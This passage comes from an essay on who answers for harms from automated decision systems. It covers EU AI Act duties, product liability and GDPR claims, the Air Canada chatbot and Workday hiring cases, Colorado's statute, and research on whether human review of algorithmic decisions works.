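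The provider must also supply instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what they must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. When appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for particular groups, which would help a bank check for bias. They must describe how the system can provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which a provider might read as permission to omit the subject if its system has no such capability. The same article still requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, so a bank that couldn't interpret it would have grounds for complaint.

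The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The bank must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. To the extent that the bank controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance.

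Only the deployer owes Mira an explanation under Article 86. Whatever the firm knows will reach her through the bank or not at all.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. CMS gives the example of a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot. The company remains a deployer if its recruiters use Copilot to summarise CVs, but it may become the provider of a high-risk system if they use it to build an agent that scores and ranks candidates.

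The original provider then loses that role for the system, but it has to help its successor. Since the amendments of July 2026, this explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But a provider does not have to help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

If Mira's bank builds a loan scorer from a general-purpose chatbot whose maker forbids this use, the bank takes on all the duties of a provider, but the maker doesn't have to give it the documentation it needs to fulfil them. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information the supplier will share, but a maker that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign. It is fair to the maker that the bank can't demand its help. The bank should conclude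 that it can't lawfully use the chatbot to score people, but a lender in a hurry may read the terms less carefully and miss the ban.

### Who pays in the European Union

The AI Act provides for fines but gives Mira no right to compensation. The EU's new product liability law looks more promising at first. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and counts software as a product. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, so it must pay for the damage a defective system causes even if the developer took all reasonable care.

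The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. A European patient might, like those the American health program passed over, get a low score because her care had been cheap, receive no follow-up, and become sicker. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

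If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the program was defective. It presumes the same if the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Even after full disclosure, the technology may be so complex that the patient would have excessive difficulty proving her case, and then she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless the country concerned has excluded that defence.

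Several companies may be liable for the same injury, such as the program's manufacturer and the maker of a faulty component. The patient can then claim the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can try to recover a share from the others. Contracts between the companies cannot limit what she receives.

None of this helps Mira, because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally. Mira lost 300 euros in interest, which lawyers call pure economic loss. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), such loss should not by itself trigger liability. The same recital excludes privacy infringements and discrimination, so Mira would fare no better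 if the bank had refused her because of her ethnicity. She might argue that the false missed payment was corrupted data, but the entry was wrong from the start, and the recitals distinguish corrupted data from breaches of data protection rules.

If the refusal had made her clinically depressed, her harm would be of a kind the directive covers. She would still have to show that the bank's formula lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect, and few courts are likely to think of a credit formula as safe or unsafe.

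The GDPR, which the directive does not affect, is a better basis for her claim. It entitles people to compensation for financial and other damage caused by a breach of its rules. One of these rules requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so Mira could claim her 300 euros from the credit bureau if it had not taken reasonable steps to distinguish her from her namesake. She might also have a claim against the bank if it had ignored signs of a mistake. But the GDPR does not cover a firm that only sold the software, for the same reason that the firm doesn't owe her an explanation.

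A third law might have helped with a claim against the firm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims under national law against people or companies at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Without the directive, Mira has to rely on ordinary national law, which in Germany, for example, rarely compensates pure economic loss caused by carelessness.

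EU law holds designers mainly liable for physical harm, and whoever handled the person's data mainly liable for a wrongful refusal. A flaw in a widely sold scoring program can cause wrongful refusals at dozens of banks, yet the company best able to fix it has the least to pay. This division might be sensible if deployers caused most wrongful refusals.

### The chatbot and the hiring tool

In North America, courts and tribunals have had to fit automated systems into older rules about who answers for an organisation's acts.

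Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline later refused the reduction because its policy didn't allow refunds after travel. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

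The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. If organisations weren't responsible for their software, they could easily avoid liability by automating. The tribunal also didn't need to know who had built the chatbot. Moffatt could recover the money from the airline, which could then take up the matter with its supplier.

In 2023, Derek Mobley instead sued the supplier, Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the applicants' employer. But the main American employment discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court did not consider Workday an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. The court said Workday could be an agent, however,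 because its customers had plausibly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, where the supplier also became responsible by taking over a judgement its customer would otherwise make. A supplier whose software only applies criteria chosen by the employer, as a spreadsheet filter does, would have a much better defence. Under a similar rule for lending, the analytics firm could point out that the bank chose the cut-off of 70, but it would find it harder to disclaim responsibility for the weights.

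In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at this stage is low. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants against practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, according to HR Dive, but Judge Rita Lin let the claim continue.

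The judge also allowed claims under California law on behalf of applicants outside California, because Workday has its headquarters there, People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reported in June. ASE, an employers' association, thinks an appeals court could overturn that part of the ruling. ASE also points to a surviving disability claim about proxies such as employment gaps, which many recruiters look at without any software.

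All these rulings concern whether the claims may proceed. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday was the employers' agent. If it was, that would not relieve the employers of liability, because a principal normally remains responsible for what it delegates.

### Colorado's statute

A Colorado statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, divides responsibility between designers and deployers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 law that never came into operation. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential public services.

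Developers must tell deployers the system's purpose, its known harmful uses, the categories of data it was trained on and its known limitations. They must also supply the information deployers need for their own notices, and say if they are withholding any.

Deployers must tell people in advance that they use such a system. If the result is adverse, they have 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of her data. She can also have factual errors corrected and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

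The statute does not require the deployer to give reasons for the decision. The bank might comply by writing "Our credit model scored your application, and we refused it because of the score", although federal credit law would still require it to give the main reasons. The statute would make a bigger difference to a job applicant like Kyle Behm. If his personality test was automated, each employer would now have to tell him that the test had counted against him and how to challenge the result.

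The duty to name the data and their sources also has a gap, because it applies only as far as the developer has given the deployer the necessary information. A developer that doesn't provide this information may be breaking the law, but the applicant can do nothing about it herself, because only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take two fifths of one employee's time.

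The provisions on discrimination are stronger. People can already sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and the new statute makes clear that both developers and deployers may be liable. The court divides fault between them according to how much each contributed to the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Companies can still buy insurance, but the statute voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct. This prevents a powerful supplier from pushing the whole cost onto its customers.

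The start date has been in some doubt. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block the earlier law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the new one. The president had also ordered the US Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. But the attorney general's draft rules of 6 October kept the January date, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date on 20 November.

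Enforcement will probably be gentle at first, because the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules appear. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stricter rules.

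### Whom should Mira be able to claim from?

To compare the possible rules, suppose the analytics firm was partly to blame for Mira's refusal. Its software matched credit records to applicants by name alone, and the bank ignored an instruction to check dates of birth. A court that knew all the facts would put 60% of the fault on the firm and 40% on the bank. Mira's loss is still 300 euros.

| Who is liable to Mira | If both can pay | If the firm is bankrupt |
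|---|---|---|
| The bank alone | 300 from the bank | 300 |
| The firm alone | 300 from the firm | 0 |
| Each for its own share | 180 from the firm, 120 from the bank | 120 |
| Both jointly, each for the full amount | 300 from either | 300 |

There is a good case for making the bank liable. Mira knows who it is, and it chose the software, set the cut-off and profits from the loans. It can compare suppliers before buying and demand compensation from them afterwards. But a small lender can't inspect a large supplier's software or negotiate its terms, and may have to pay for faults it could not have found.

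The firm can prevent more mistakes at lower cost, because correcting the matching once corrects it for every bank that uses the program. If only the banks pay for mistakes, the firm will fix the fault only when they complain enough. But the firm can't see how each bank uses the program, and it would be unfair to make it pay when a bank skipped the check on dates of birth.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is a sensible way to divide the cost between the companies, but if it also determined what Mira receives, she would have to investigate two companies to recover 300 euros and would bear part of the loss herself if one of them went bankrupt. Colorado's statute has this weakness because it creates no new joint liability, and the state's general rule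 is that each defendant pays only its own share.

Joint liability seems best for Mira. She could claim everything from the bank, and the bank and the firm could argue about the 60% without her. The usual objection is that a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay all the damages. That is a real drawback, but the bank chose the firm and could have required it to carry insurance, whereas Mira had no say in either. The firm needs some protection too, and it would be reasonable to limit its liability, as Colorado does, to uses that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

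An explanation is harder to split between two parties than a bill. If the bank and the firm each owed Mira half of it, she would again have to go from one office to another. The bank should owe her the whole explanation, even if the firm tells it nothing. A bank that knew this would ask how much a missed payment counts against an applicant, and why, before it bought the software.

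## Operators, human review and misplaced blame

A bank can present the loan officer who confirms a refusal as proof that a person made the decision, and can blame her if the decision turns out to be wrong. Whether either is fair depends on what she could have done with Mira's file.

### What makes a review meaningful

A human review is meaningful if the reviewer could reach a different result and would do so given a good reason. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system, enough time, information beyond the score, and the competence to judge it. Suppose Mira's loan officer confirms 150 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. She has three minutes for each, which is enough to read the three facts in the file but not to phone the credit bureau. If her screen showed only "64, refuse", even an hour per file wouldn't help her.

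European regulators set a similar test in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything added by the person affected. The guidelines, as summarised, don't set a minimum review time, but nobody can assess all the relevant data in a few seconds.

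This matters because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so Mira loses its protections if the loan officer really weighs her case. A bank therefore has an incentive to put an employee at the end of the process and change nothing else. The guidelines are meant to prevent this. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that a decision still falls under the prohibition if employees merely rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

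The legal function of a review also depends on its timing. A review before the decision can make the decision a human one, but letting people complain about an automated refusal afterwards can't. A later review is a safeguard for people whom an organisation has lawfully subjected to an automated decision, and the ICO notes that it is required only case by case.

### The Uber fine

Uber received the largest penalty so far for breaking this rule. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection authorities, describes how 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of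 fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions.

The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber responds that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. It calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

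The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The chance to dispute a suspension is also a weak defence, because it comes after the driver has lost the income. Uber's strongest argument is its factual claim about permanent deactivations, and a court will have to examine what its employees did. The company has stopped the practices and appealed, and there is no final judgment. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, according to the trade site PPC Land, and the legal maximum is 4%.

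In an earlier dispute, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement hardly more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had and the drivers had never had a chance to speak to them. Mira's loan officer, who has only three minutes, would probably fail the same test.

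### New rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and name a contact person who can discuss the facts with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. These duties of explanation and review also apply to decisions that software only supported, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee make the final decision.

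The directive also requires that the people who oversee the system have the competence, training and authority to override it, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing their job. The usual list of conditions omits this protection from punishment. A loan officer may have formal authority to approve Mira but avoid using it if her manager treats every override as a mistake. The directive is vaguer about time, requiring only "sufficient human resources".

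National laws implementing the directive were due by 2 December 2026, but most countries missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). A driver in Berlin generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law adopts it, so for now she has to rely on the GDPR.

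The delay affects many people, since about 43 million work through platforms in the EU. Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own reports from outside Europe, but they suggest that wrongful deactivation is not rare.

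In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in hiring as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that volunteer will examine how employers use screening tools, and whether applicants can exercise their rights under Article 22 and get access to their data. The authorities will need to find out whether recruiters read the applications that the software rejects, because if recruiters see only the top of a ranking, the software alone has rejected everyone else.

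### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator nearest to a failure can absorb the blame for it, despite having had little control over the system, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they suddenly had to do it with unreliable instruments.

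Drawing on research into industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen when every component works as its designers specified, because the danger lies in how the components and people interact. Blaming one part or person for such an accident does not remove the danger. Boeing, for instance, did not tell pilots about important differences in a new subsystem of its 737 MAX, and fatal crashes followed.

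In the best-known case involving a learning system, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

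The investigators also found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and had programmed its system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking at false alarms. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and had done too little to keep drivers attentive.

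Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, because she could have put the phone away, and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. But it was unjust that she was criminally punished and the managers who removed the second driver were not. They knew, or should have known, that a person who watches a car drive itself for hours will stop paying attention, and their decisions made her lapse likely and deadly.

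### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that we should expect such lapses. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand meaningful human input. According to Green, they all assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't do.

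Green's second claim is that a government agency can justify using a flawed or controversial system by pointing to the human reviewer as a safeguard. The review policy makes the system look acceptable without making it safer, and the agency can blame the reviewer when the system fails. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that experiments support the planned form of oversight. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it.

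The experiments mostly support his first claim. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The table shows how often the radiologists were right.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
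| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given some deliberately wrong advice.

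*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This is awkward for human oversight, because organisations usually buy a system believing it is better than their staff.

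### When explanations help the reviewer

Explanations did little to help the clinicians who worked with a biased model, and they can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found an exception. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. They made little difference when the answer was already easy to check or the explanation was as hard to follow as the maze.

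This suggests that the better explanation for a loan officer reviewing a decision may have little to do with the model. "Missed payment: −10" shows her how the score came about, but doesn't make it any easier to check whether Mira missed the payment. If the screen showed the bureau's entry beside the application, with both dates of birth, she could see in seconds that the entry belongs to someone else with the same name.

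Changing the order of work can help too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by deciding for themselves first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, participants liked them less, and a bank that wants 150 confirmations a day would probably object to them even more.

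### Evidence that review can work

The best reply to Green is a study of experienced workers in a real office. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to score calls about possible child neglect, and call workers decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown with those the tool should have shown. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

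*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) later reported that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates at which Black and White children were selected for investigation would have been 20%. With the workers' decisions, it was 9%. The smaller gap shows that the workers were not just confirming scores, though it doesn't prove that their individual decisions were better.

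Unlike many reviewers, they knew the job and had heard or read the allegations, which the model did not use. Bail judges also have information that a model doesn't, yet Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Reviewers can evidently have authority and extra information and still use them badly.

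Whether a review reduces mistakes also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, c the share of those that she reverses, and r the share of correct refusals that she reverses by mistake. The review reduces the number of mistakes only if

**c × w > r × (1 − w)**

Suppose the loan officer reverses half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. The table compares reviewing every refusal with reviewing only those that applicants contest with documents.

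| | Every refusal | Contested with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals among them | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 30 | 15 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 47 | 1 |
| Change in mistakes | 17 more | 14 fewer |

The same officer does harm in the first column and good in the second, because many more of the contested refusals there are wrong. She would also have more time for each. But this works only if people know they can ask for human review. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. A low override rate alone can't show whether the reviewers are careless or the model is good, so an organisation could also test its reviewers by slipping files with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

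Green's evidence is therefore a strong argument against assuming that review works, but not against review that an organisation has designed for the task and tested. He proposes asking agencies for evidence that their oversight works, which would allow review of this kind.

### A judge with a secret score

In *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, the reviewer was a sentencing judge with plenty of authority. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

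Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. The court replied that he could check the public records and his own answers on which the score was based, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It upheld the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that future reports must include written warnings. These tell judges that:

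- the method is secret
- the scores describe groups rather than individuals
- nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised concerns about bias against minorities
- the tool was not developed for sentencing

The warnings did not exist when Loomis was sentenced, so his case can't show whether they work. There is reason to doubt that they do, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. She can ignore the score, trust it, or guess how much to discount it. If she is supposed to ignore it, leaving it out of the report would be simpler. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

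The judge had the required authority and general competence, and he presumably could have taken more time, but he lacked the information he needed to assess the score. It was fair to ask him why he thought six years was appropriate, and he had reasons to give. He could not answer for the claim that Loomis was a high risk, because he was repeating a conclusion whose basis neither he nor Loomis could examine.

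### When the loan officer should answer

An operator can always answer for her own part, even if that means admitting that she clicked "confirm" without reading the file. It is fair to hold her answerable for the decision itself only if she could have changed it when she had good reason to. For that, she needs authority, time, information and competence, and she must be able to use them without risking her job.

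Suppose the loan officer had twenty minutes, saw that the bureau's entry gave a different date of birth from Mira's application, and confirmed the refusal anyway. Mira can rightly ask her why, and unless the officer has an excuse, she deserves some blame. If the officer had only three minutes and saw only the score, Mira's question should go to the manager who set the officer's quota and designed her screen. The case against the manager is stronger if the officer complained about the quota and the manager ignored her.

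Blame is harder to assign when an operator has only partial control. Vasquez could brake and had a duty to watch the road, so she had to answer for looking away. Her blame did not reduce that of Uber's managers, because blame is not a fixed amount to divide between them. Likewise, a bank officer's carelessness doesn't excuse a manager who relied on a check that he had never tested, and Mira should not have to work out which of them failed before the bank corrects her file.
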